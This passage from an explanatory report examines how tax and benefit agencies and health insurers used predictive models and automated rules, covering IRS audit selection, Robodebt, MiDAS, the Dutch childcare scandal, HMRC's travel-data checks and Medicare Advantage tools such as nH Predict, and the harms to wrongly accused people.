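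The researchers compared classification, which predicts *whether* a taxpayer owes at least $200 more than they reported, with regression, which predicts *how much* more they owe. Each model ranked the taxpayers in a part of the random sample held out of training and selected the top 0.644%, equivalent to about 1.1 million audits a year nationally. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple statistical method, approximates the IRS's traditional approach.

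| Model | What it predicts | Revenue | Audits that found less than $200 | Cost of the audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Whether | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Gradient boosting | Whether | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | How much | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
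| Gradient boosting | How much | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | $0.50 billion |
| Perfect knowledge | How much | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

The more accurate classifiers made far fewer fruitless selections than the simple one, but they raised less money and shifted audits towards people with low and middle incomes. The random forest classifier selected no one in the top fifth of incomes. Black and colleagues suggest that misreporting by people with high incomes is harder to predict. If so, a model that selects near-certain errors will rank a small, obvious mistake by a cleaner above a large, doubtful one by a lawyer.

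Predicting the amount owed more than tripled the random forest's revenue and moved audits towards high incomes, but it also produced many more false positives. On these figures, the regression model would audit about 262,000 people a year who owed less than an extra $200, compared with about 39,000 for the classifier. After audit costs, the regression model brings in roughly $30,000 more for each additional fruitless audit. Many people would accept that exchange, particularly if the extra audits fall on wealthier taxpayers who can afford an accountant, but the revenue figure leaves out those taxpayers' time and worry.

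Some of the classifier's weakness comes from the $200 threshold in its label, which puts a debt of $201 in the same class as one of $200,000. When Black and colleagues raised the threshold to $5,000, the random forest classifier's revenue rose to $6.48 billion, but its audits became even more concentrated on people with lower incomes. With a $10,000 threshold, it selected almost only people with high incomes and raised about $10.1 billion, nearly as much as regression.

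The researchers also tried keeping the original label and adding fairness constraints, a standard technique in machine learning. They trained the random forest classifier to catch the same share of misreporters at every income level, which reduced its revenue to $0.69 billion. This constraint still did not achieve equal treatment, because it applied to all the model's predictions and the IRS would act only on the top 0.644%. A simpler rule that audit rates must never fall as income rises reduced revenue by only $50 million. But regression raised over three times as much as either constrained model and came closer to the choices of an IRS with perfect information.

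Predicting the amount may also reduce the racial disparity. SIEPR reports that in the early version of Elzayn and colleagues' study, a model that predicted whether people had underreported at least $100 selected more Black taxpayers than one that predicted the amount underreported. In the later version, however, when a model was limited to credit overclaims, the researchers found no evidence that the choice between these two predictions caused the IRS's own disparity.

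### The highest return on each dollar

Those tests fixed the number of audits. Black and colleagues next gave the simulated IRS $125 million to spend, which they estimated was about the annual average for 2010 to 2014, and chose the audits with the highest return per dollar. Almost all of them fell on people with lower incomes, whichever model made the predictions. Audits in the top tenth of incomes could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, so they returned less per dollar even though they found larger sums.

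This rule seems clearly better for an agency that cares only about revenue. With the random forest regression model, it raised $21.1 billion, compared with $2.2 billion when the IRS audited taxpayers in descending order of predicted amount until the money ran out. But it requires auditing a great many people. A budget of $125 million would pay for more than five million postal audits at about $23 each, and about a third of the selected audits found less than $200.

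The $21.1 billion figure is probably much too high. The researchers took the costs from ordinary audits but the revenue from research audits, which are far more thorough, so they in effect assumed that a cheap audit by letter finds everything a line-by-line examination would. They also counted only the examiner's time as a cost, leaving out appeals and overheads.

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025), a later study based on the IRS's internal accounts and enforcement logs, suggests the opposite. It estimated that an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half. If so, an IRS that maximised its return would shift money towards auditing people with high incomes, and the pattern in the earlier simulation may come from what it counted as a cost and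 a return.

An audit's immediate return also leaves out its effect on people's later behaviour. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally make people report their taxes much more accurately in later years, but postal audits sometimes make them less compliant. A postal audit could therefore earn a high return this year and lose some of it later.

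### The case for targeting credits

The IRS had reasons to concentrate on credits. An overclaimed credit is public money paid to someone who does not qualify for it, and stopping a payment is easier than recovering it later. The share of EITC payments that were improper rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, although many errors were honest mistakes. The EITC also depends on political support. In 1997 the Clinton administration and House Republicans agreed to preserve its funding in return for stricter enforcement.

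Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, and the government lists the EITC as a high-priority programme. In practice, this obliges the IRS to audit a minimum number of EITC returns at random. This requirement does not dictate how the IRS chooses its ordinary audits, and Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the agency to prioritise credit overclaims over other unpaid tax. But the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) concluded that the emphasis on improper payments led Congress and two watchdogs to push for more EITC audits. Unpaid tax on business income does not count towards the improper-payment rate, so an agency under pressure to lower that rate has less reason to look for it.

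Staff losses also made it easier to audit EITC claimants than businesses. The committee reports that the IRS's budget fell by more than 22% between 2010 and 2021, and that the agency lost more of the senior staff who handle complex audits than of the examiners who handle EITC claims. Managers could still send audit letters when they had nobody to examine a business. The staff losses are a good explanation of why the IRS audited so many EITC claimants, but a weaker defence of how it chose among them. When the researchers selected returns for total underreporting, they picked fewer Black claimants than the IRS did, even with the share of audits going to returns with substantial business income kept unchanged.

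### What the IRS has changed since 2023

In a September letter to the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings, which its own research had confirmed. It promised far fewer postal audits of refundable credits and said it had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live. It also announced two pilots of new selection methods and said it would publish the results.

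TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in the 2023 fiscal year and 86,521 in 2024, a drop of 53%. The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. Cutting EITC audits reduces the number of Black claimants who face one, but it does not necessarily make selection more equal. If the IRS halves these audits but selects claimants in the same way, a Black claimant is still about three times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant.

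Changes to the selection method matter more for that ratio. In 2024 the IRS introduced a new scoring model within the existing Dependent Database. One of two pilots tests a machine-learning model that could replace the database's rules, but it still looks for ineligible credit claims. That pilot was due to begin in the 2025 fiscal year and report about a year later. The other looks for false business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or other refundable credits, and so tests part of what Elzayn and colleagues proposed. It began in August 2024, and the IRS expected preliminary results in June 2025.

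As of May 2025, the IRS had not decided what would count as success. It evaluates new models by the amount of money assessed or protected and by the no-change rate, and TIGTA found no target for reducing disparities by race or any other characteristic. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. In 2024, GAO had recommended that the IRS also calculate the no-change rate excluding audits in which the taxpayer did not answer its letters, and in January 2025 the IRS said it planned to do so that June.

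How far the change goes may depend on funding, because business audits need skilled staff. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the IRS nearly $80 billion over ten years. By the end of March 2026 the agency had spent $16.5 billion, or 64% of its current funding under the act, according to *Snapshot*, a summary of that spending. This implies that the total has shrunk to about $26 billion. FedScoop reports that staff shortages contributed to a growing backlog of work in the 2026 filing season.

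## Counting money recovered and not the people wrongly accused

The IRS counts an unanswered audit letter as an error found. Benefit agencies in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and the UK have worked similarly, and in each place thousands of people who had done nothing wrong lost money or went without payments.

Officials searched the records for discrepancies, such as an employer reporting more pay than a claimant had declared. They treated each discrepancy as a likely overpayment and left the claimant to disprove it. If the claimant gave no satisfactory answer, officials stopped the benefit or demanded money back, and the amount counted towards the programme's results.

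In an invented example, an agency finds 1,000 discrepancies of £1,000 each. In 300 cases it has overpaid someone. The other 700 people owe nothing, but they can prove it only with old payslips, and the agency records a debt against everyone who doesn't send any.

| Share of the 700 who prove they owe nothing | Debts the agency records | Amount nobody really owes |
|---|---|---|
| All | £300,000 | £0 |
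| Half | £650,000 | £350,000 |
| A quarter | £825,000 | £525,000 |

The agency's results look best when the fewest innocent people manage to reply. Nobody has to block replies deliberately, since an out-of-date address has the same effect. With the fraud models described earlier, a false positive at least wasted staff time. Here it looks like income unless the accused person appeals and proves the mistake, and even then the total is only reduced later.

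### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia's Department of Human Services had compared tax and welfare records for years. Each year, staff selected about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, read each one, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked employers for details. In 2015 the government approved a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to deal with 866,857 discrepancies from three earlier tax years and do most of the work online. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated what followed. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's overview.

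The National Anti-Corruption Commission's later investigation, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), describes the rule. The system took the pay that employers had reported to the tax office for a year, divided it equally among the fortnights, and compared the result with what the claimant had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the claimant had to explain why. If they didn't, the department demanded repayment and could add a 10% penalty.

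Consider two people who each earned A$26,000 in a year and claimed benefit for the last 13 of its 26 fortnights.

| | Pay per fortnight before claiming | Pay per fortnight on benefit | Pay declared on benefit | Averaged pay per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimant | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Claimant who hid earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 |

The annual tax figure is the same for both, so no calculation based on it can distinguish them. In each case the system calculates A$1,000 of undeclared income in every benefit fortnight, or A$13,000 in total. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100 a fortnight (the real rates varied). The supposed overpayment is A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights, and the penalty raises it to A$6,435, even though the honest claimant owes nothing.

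Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had a year much like the honest claimant's. She worked full-time for six months, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit, and the department averaged her pay over all twelve months. Few people on benefits earn a steady wage. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed benefit records for the inquiry, reported on Austaxpolicy that fewer than 3% of people on youth payments who had earnings had a stable income over the year. Among people with earnings, the figure was about 5% for the main unemployment benefit and at most 10% for any payment he analysed. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. Australian law bases these benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get support when they have no work.

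Averaging might have done less damage if most people had been able to correct it, but the department had made that difficult. Some cases went back five years, although its own website had told claimants to keep payslips for six months. It wrote to former claimants at whatever address it still held. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people use the website, because the expected savings depended on employing few staff. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some people logged on and confirmed that the annual figure was correct, as it often was, without being warned that the department would then average it. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

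According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. People told the court about financial hardship, anxiety and their shame at being called welfare cheats. One mother said her son had taken his own life after the government demanded repayment of a debt she said he did not owe.

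Not every debt under the scheme was false. About 202,000 members of the class action had debts that the department had calculated from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, and the court thought their claims were weak. Some people whose debts were calculated from averaged income may also have owed something, but the court objected that an average could not establish whether they did.

### Why the errors did not stop Robodebt

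Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that income would be assessed the same way as before. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure. In the inquiry's view, public servants went to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

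By early 2017 newspapers had published many reports of mistaken debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated and concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. The calculations may well have been correct, but that information did not show when people had earned the money. The American health model was likewise accurate about costs but not about illness.

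Several members of the appeals tribunal also ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases and did not appeal, but carried on averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not easily find out about them. The minister did not announce that the department would stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General had advised that they could not support a debt on their own.

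The scheme also lost money. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, a transcript on the Department of Social Services' website, the minister quotes the inquiry's estimate that Robodebt cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, for a net loss of about A$565 million. This implies that it saved only about A$406 million before these costs. Part of the shortfall arose because the scheme's website worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

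Successive findings have clarified how much officials knew. The Federal Court said in 2021 that ministers and senior public servants should have realised averaging was unreliable, but found little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. Two years later the Royal Commission described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

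The government has since refunded or cancelled the averaged debts. A 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share, an average of A$3,800 each. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

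### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

Michigan had already made the same averaging mistake, with harsher penalties. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law journal article on welfare fraud detection, describes how the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a US$47 million computer system, in 2013. At about the same time, the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators.

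MiDAS spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly across its weeks. Someone who earned $800 a week for six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefit for the other seven would appear to have earned about $369 in every week of the quarter. If that person truthfully reported no earnings after losing the job, the system would detect a discrepancy.

It then posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. MiDAS was checking claims up to six years old, so many people had since found work and no longer had reason to look at their accounts. The agency did not tell them about the questionnaire by letter, email or phone. If a person did not answer, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS automatically recorded a finding of fraud. People could therefore be accused of deliberate dishonesty because they had not seen a message, an accusation that Robodebt's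 debt notices did not usually make.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency accused more than 40,000 people of fraud. It demanded up to four times the original benefit, plus interest, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. The penalties it collected each year rose from $3 million to $69 million, which would have looked like a great success if judged by money recovered.

A later review of about 22,000 of MiDAS's 40,000 fraud findings concluded that 93% were wrong. Gilman attributes the review to the agency in one place and, through a court judgment, to the state's auditor general in another. The wrong findings were cases that did not involve fraud, though some of those people may still have been overpaid by mistake. Even so, a precision of 7% is very low for a system that imposed penalties without any human review.

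More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy, though Gilman also gives a count of more than 11,000. Some lost their homes, and others struggled to find work because the fraud finding appeared in background checks. Appeals offered little protection, because people had 30 days to appeal and the vast majority learned of the finding after the deadline. The agency left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered.

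Michigan stopped the automated findings in 2015, after pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and newspaper coverage. In 2017 it refunded $20.8 million and passed a law that requires a person to take part in any finding of fraud. It also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A class action against the agency ended in 2024 with a $20 million settlement, and two of the companies that worked on the system settled another case that year for a combined $180,000. A further $55 million settlement, for people who had to repay money before the agency had resolved their appeals, was awaiting final approval in April 2025. Claimants were also still arguing in court that the agency had broken an earlier promise to have people review each accusation.

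### How far was the algorithm to blame in the Netherlands?

The Dutch tax authority pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 90% for families on low incomes. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones. Unlike MiDAS and Robodebt, this model learned from past cases. The tax authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud and forced them to repay sums they often could not afford. Authorities took more than 1,600 children from affected families into care. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

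Gilman gives the algorithm a major role, as does Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. In this account, the system associated low income and a migrant background with fraud, so suspicion fell on the families with the least money to fight it. The tax authority processed data on applicants' nationality, and Gilman cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely as others to come under suspicion. Parents had to prove their innocence without being able to find out why the authority had accused them or which document was missing.

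Other parts of the system did at least as much damage and would have done so without a model. The tax authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who had lost a receipt could face the same debt as one who had invented a child. The country's highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. Suppose a family received €10,000 in benefit for a year and had to pay €2,000 of the childcare bill itself. If the parents could prove payment of only €1,800, the authority could reclaim the entire €10,000, fifty times the €200 in dispute.

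Investigators also pursued whole childcare agencies they suspected of fraud, and stopped payments to the parents who used them before establishing what each family had done. A family could therefore come under suspicion even with a low risk score. A parliamentary inquiry criticised officials for assuming that 80% of the recipients were fraudsters. If an agency's customers came mostly from one community, investigating them as a group would produce a large ethnic disparity even without an algorithm, so the 3.52 figure does not show how much of the disparity the model caused.

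The model probably had more influence on which families officials examined than on what happened to them next. Removing nationality from its inputs might have spread the accusations more evenly, but families would still have had to repay a full year's benefit over a small gap in their paperwork. Staff review of the selections still does not excuse the use of the model, because a high score gave staff a reason to expect fraud before they opened the file, and everyone involved knew, or could have known, how severe the consequences of a selection might be.

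The government has promised victims a standard payment of €30,000. Gilman reports that these payments were delayed, and in 2026 the affair still had not ended for many of the families.

### Child Benefit and the missing payroll check

The UK's tax authority, HMRC, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and relies on them to report a move abroad. To find people who had left without telling it, HMRC arranged for the Home Office to match its records with airline data and identify claimants who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened when HMRC expanded this scheme after a successful pilot. Both departments knew that travel data could not prove where someone lived. For example, someone who cancelled a trip just before departure could appear to have left the country.

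In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and excluded people who were still working in the UK. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It concluded that 61% were ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. On this basis, it forecast that the programme would prevent £14 of fraud and error for every £1 spent, whereas government departments usually expect at least £3.

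Experienced staff were not available in time for the first full rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary staff. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. The matching also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only afterwards. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent people an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

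The auditors compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those that the payroll check removed.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches HMRC investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 34% | 37% |
| Removed by the payroll check | 13%, before suspension | 22%, after suspension |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0% | 3% |

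These figures come from HMRC's management data, which the auditors analysed but did not audit. They show that 14,156 eligible people lost payments, or 59% of everyone in the rollout. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, and others have reported "more than 8,000". That number matches the 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible after an enquiry, but it leaves out another 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared after HMRC had already suspended their payments.

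HMRC's chief executive gave MPs slightly later figures in September (Marks, 2026). By 27 July HMRC had found about 14,400 people eligible and 9,300 ineligible, so 39% of the cases it had closed were ineligible. The share of wrongly suspended families looked much higher in early press counts, probably because HMRC cleared eligible families first. At the end of November it had closed 11,800 cases and found only 8% of them ineligible. It closed most of the ineligible cases in January and February.

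Some of those 9,300 people may be eligible. HMRC ended payments to anyone who did not reply, so its count of ineligible claimants probably includes people who never saw the letter or felt unable to fill in the form. The count fell by about 300 between March and July as HMRC reconsidered cases.

Restoring the payroll check would not have prevented most of the wrongful suspensions. The check eventually cleared 5,327 people, 38% of those who were eligible. Experienced staff might have cleared more, but many of the other 8,829 eligible people would still have lost their payments, because HMRC suspended payments before asking questions. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people HMRC investigated were eligible. Many people there fly out of the UK and return across the land border from Ireland, so the flight data recorded only their departure.

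### Were the Child Benefit checks worthwhile?

The National Audit Office criticised the rollout but concluded that HMRC should not let the experience deter it from trying new methods. Its head, Gareth Davies, told Dunton that it was right for HMRC to look for new ways to tackle fraud and error. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, called the method promising but described the suspensions as deeply distressing for families.

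A rough calculation supports them. HMRC's estimated savings of £60 million come to about £4,200 for each of the 14,400 eligible people. Ignoring staff costs, the exercise did more good than harm if the average burden on an eligible family was below that amount. A family with two children receives about £45 a week at 2026–27 rates, so a twelve-week suspension would leave the family without about £540, which HMRC would later repay. Some families suffered far more than the missing sum suggests, but an average burden of over £4,000 seems unlikely.

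However, HMRC could have avoided much of this harm cheaply by giving everyone a month to reply before suspending payments. If the 9,300 ineligible claimants each had two children, the extra month would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the savings, and many of the 14,400 eligible families might never have missed a payment. HMRC had reason to think suspension would affect eligible people, because 39% of those it suspended in the pilot had turned out to be eligible. Its assessment before the rollout described the effect on them as a "small additional administrational burden".

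The forecast return of 14 to 1 left out any cost to families, so this opportunity could not be seen in it. During the rollout, managers monitored how many claims were compliant and how much loss they had prevented, but had no direct measure or target for claimants' experience. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore payments.

HMRC did count phone calls, which rose sharply in early October. In mid-October it realised that it needed to act, but it still opened more than 9,800 enquiries, about 40% of the total, in the two weeks from 13 October. Complaints about Child Benefit checks as a whole had not increased. HMRC later cited the low number of complaints as evidence about claimants' experience, along with the low level of compensation, which only 51 people had received by April 2026. There may have been few compensation claims because few people suffered, or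 because few knew they could claim.

HMRC corrected itself much faster than the Australian and Michigan agencies. Within two to four weeks it brought back a simpler payroll check, let people confirm their eligibility by phone and apologised. When it restarted the programme in March 2026, it checked payroll records first, added ferry and rail data, and gave people a month to reply before suspending payments. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, of which nearly half concerned ineligible claimants. If eligible families again tend to reply first, the ineligible share may rise as more enquiries close.

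### Savings that officials promised in advance

Apart from the Dutch model, the software in these cases did not learn from data. Robodebt divided a year's pay into equal parts, MiDAS treated a missing reply as fraud, and the Child Benefit checks matched names to flights. These systems had no training loss, so fairer training data could not have fixed them. The single objective was in the institutions' budgets and performance measures, and officials chose or kept rules that served it. To change the results, officials would have had to change what they counted or who had to prove what.

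Software still mattered because it let the agencies act on weak evidence at a much larger scale. Australian staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, but from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. A caseworker who phoned even a few of those claimants would soon have learned that their pay varied. But human involvement is not enough of a safeguard. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, rather than an automated system, decided to suspend each payment, but those staff were following a procedure that required them to suspend first.

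In both Australia and the UK, officials estimated the savings before they knew how the full programme would work. The Australian department had found hundreds of thousands of discrepancies and assumed that a great deal of debt was left to collect. But staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files from each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. The remaining files were bound to be less profitable on average. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such forecasts and show them to the finance department so that it could test them.

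HMRC based its forecast of £366 million in savings over five years on a pilot in which experienced staff checked payroll records first. It then began the rollout without those staff or that check. Marks now expects the savings to be lower than the £350 million in the government's 2024 budget, and HMRC is working with the Home Office to limit the shortfall. One proposal is to search a longer period of travel history. The accidental switch to five years of data in 2025 made HMRC more likely to question parents about absences from before their child was born. Marks says any extension will include safeguards against this and against investigating the same person twice.

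## Health insurers and the cost of care

A health insurer can also measure its savings before it knows what harm or expense they cause other people. The incentive to save is clearest in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public Medicare scheme. Medicare pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, so the insurer can put money it does not spend on care towards profit, lower premiums or extra benefits.

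Suppose an 80-year-old member breaks her hip. Before she leaves hospital, her doctors ask the insurer to approve payment for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where she would have nursing and physiotherapy until she can manage at home. This request is called prior authorisation. If the insurer agrees, it or a contractor forecasts how long she will need and decides when to stop paying. For cheaper care, such as a blood test, the insurer usually waits for the bill before deciding whether to pay, which is called claim review. A patient can appeal against a refusal, first to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer.

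Insurers can use software at every stage, to approve simple requests, pass doubtful ones to a nurse or doctor, forecast the length of a stay, compare a bill with a list of accepted treatments, or predict who will appeal. Insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions for Medicare Advantage members in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

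### What the accounts leave out

In 2022 a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average, while 30 days of care at home cost $1,907, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations based the report on 280,000 pages of insurers' documents. At those prices, sending a patient home instead saves about $12,700, and the saving appears in the accounts almost at once.

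If she recovers badly at home, the harm is much harder to count, because nobody can observe whether she would have recovered better in the facility. The insurer normally pays if she falls and returns to hospital, so an insurer that cared only about money would avoid refusals that lead to expensive complications. But it pays nothing if she never walks unaided again but needs no further treatment, or if her daughter gives up work to look after her.

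Refusing care also saves an insurer far more than automating approvals. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, estimated in October 2022 that 225,000 refusals of inpatient stays had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,100 each. It expected automatic approval of up to 174,000 stays to save at most $13.3 million in staff time, or about $76 each. Earlier that year, CVS had shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

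### nH Predict and the length of a stay

The best-known tool in these disputes is nH Predict, owned by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth's Optum division bought in 2020. It uses the experience of similar patients to forecast how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The subcommittee obtained a 2019 forecast of 16.6 days for one patient in a nursing facility. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day.

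Even a forecast that is right on average makes a bad deadline for ending coverage, because some patients need longer than the average. If three similar patients need 10, 15 and 25 days of care, the average is 16.7 days. If the insurer stops paying after 17 days, the third patient loses eight days of care and the other two are unaffected. The average stay falls to 14 days. A model retrained on these shortened stays would then forecast 14 days for the next similar patient, although patients' needs had not changed.

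The forecast's influence on decisions is disputed. A January 2022 presentation described naviHealth staff completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, told the subcommittee that the tool did not decide admissions to nursing facilities and that the presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise. It also says only human reviewers can issue final refusals. The subcommittee cites reporting by the news site STAT that the company set staff performance goals for closely following the algorithm's recommendations. If that is correct, the forecast had become a target for staff, and a reviewer who gave a slow-healing patient more time risked a worse appraisal.

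Patients and the estates of deceased members sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that it used nH Predict to override doctors' judgement, although its plan documents promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let their breach-of-contract claims proceed (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*).

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The lawyers Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the court allowed this because the case concerns whether the insurer kept its contractual promises. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its formal answer and gave the plaintiffs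 until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The parties were still preparing to argue whether the case could proceed as a class action, and the court had not ruled on whether nH Predict caused any wrongful refusal.

### Refusals that the overall rate concealed

There is firmer evidence that UnitedHealthcare began refusing much more post-hospital care, whatever the reason. The subcommittee obtained the rates at which the insurer refused Medicare Advantage members' requests for prior authorisation.

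| UnitedHealthcare requests | Refused in 2019 | Refused in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All care in facilities after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The overall refusal rate hardly changed because these facilities account for only a small share of all requests. Regulators collected only the overall rate, so they could not have seen the increase. In 2022, CVS also refused requests for care after a hospital stay at about three times its overall rate, and Humana, the third insurer in the investigation, refused them at more than 16 times its overall rate.

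UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing facilities rose most sharply once naviHealth was managing these requests, and 2022 was its first full year of doing so. The timing suggests that naviHealth contributed to the rise, but other things changed too. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare was testing a separate model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. Minutes of an internal meeting recorded faster reviews and more refusals. The company attributed the extra refusals to evidence against treatment that the original reviewers had missed. That would be a legitimate reason for the rate to rise, but checking it would require examining the extra refusals and looking for missed evidence in favour of treatment.

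Refusals can increase without new software. Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. During that time, Humana gave many more of its reviewers training that stressed the high cost of these hospitals. The subcommittee found no evidence that predictive technology caused the increase. Part of the increase may have been a return to normal, because Humana had relaxed some requirements during the pandemic.

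### Setting a threshold at CVS and eviCore

A model that can only approve requests can still affect how many the insurer refuses, because someone has to choose its approval threshold. In 2019 CVS trained a model on past requests for inpatient stays, labelled with the company's own decisions, to predict the probability that its staff would approve a request. The model would approve requests above the threshold and leave the rest to people. Like the UK's model for benefit advances, it could learn the mistakes in past staff decisions.

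CVS tested two thresholds on nearly half a million requests from Medicare Advantage members. It counted an automatic approval as a "mistake" if its staff thought the request should have been refused.

| Threshold | "Mistake" approvals | Net effect on costs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise savings | 1.5% | Saves about $3.6 million |
| Maximise automatic approvals | 2.1% | Loses over $400,000 |

The looser threshold added more than $8 million in medical costs but worsened the net result by only about $4 million, which implies that faster approvals saved roughly $4 million in staff time. The calculation leaves out the benefit to patients of a quick answer and the harm to those whom a reviewer wrongly refuses. If it had included them, the looser threshold might have been the better one.

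Mistakes were about ten times as common for post-hospital care as for acute hospital stays (5.2% against 0.5%). CVS staff proposed automatically approving only 2% of requests for post-hospital care, compared with 12.2% across Medicare Advantage. CVS first used the model for real decisions in May 2023, and only for skilled nursing facilities, so the model cannot explain the refusal rates of 2019 to 2022.

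Insurers can also leave the threshold to a contractor. eviCore, owned by the insurer Cigna, handles more than 60% of CVS's prior authorisation requests, mostly for specialised services. In 2024 journalists reported that its software approved requests that seemed likely enough to pass, and that insiders called the adjustable threshold "the dial". A higher setting sends more requests to human reviewers, which tends to produce more refusals. The Senate investigation contains no sign that this happened to CVS's members, since refusal rates for the services eviCore handled stayed stable from 2019 to 2022 and were well below those for care after a hospital stay. But the number of requests grew significantly, so the number of refusals probably grew too.

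### PxDx and the price of saying no

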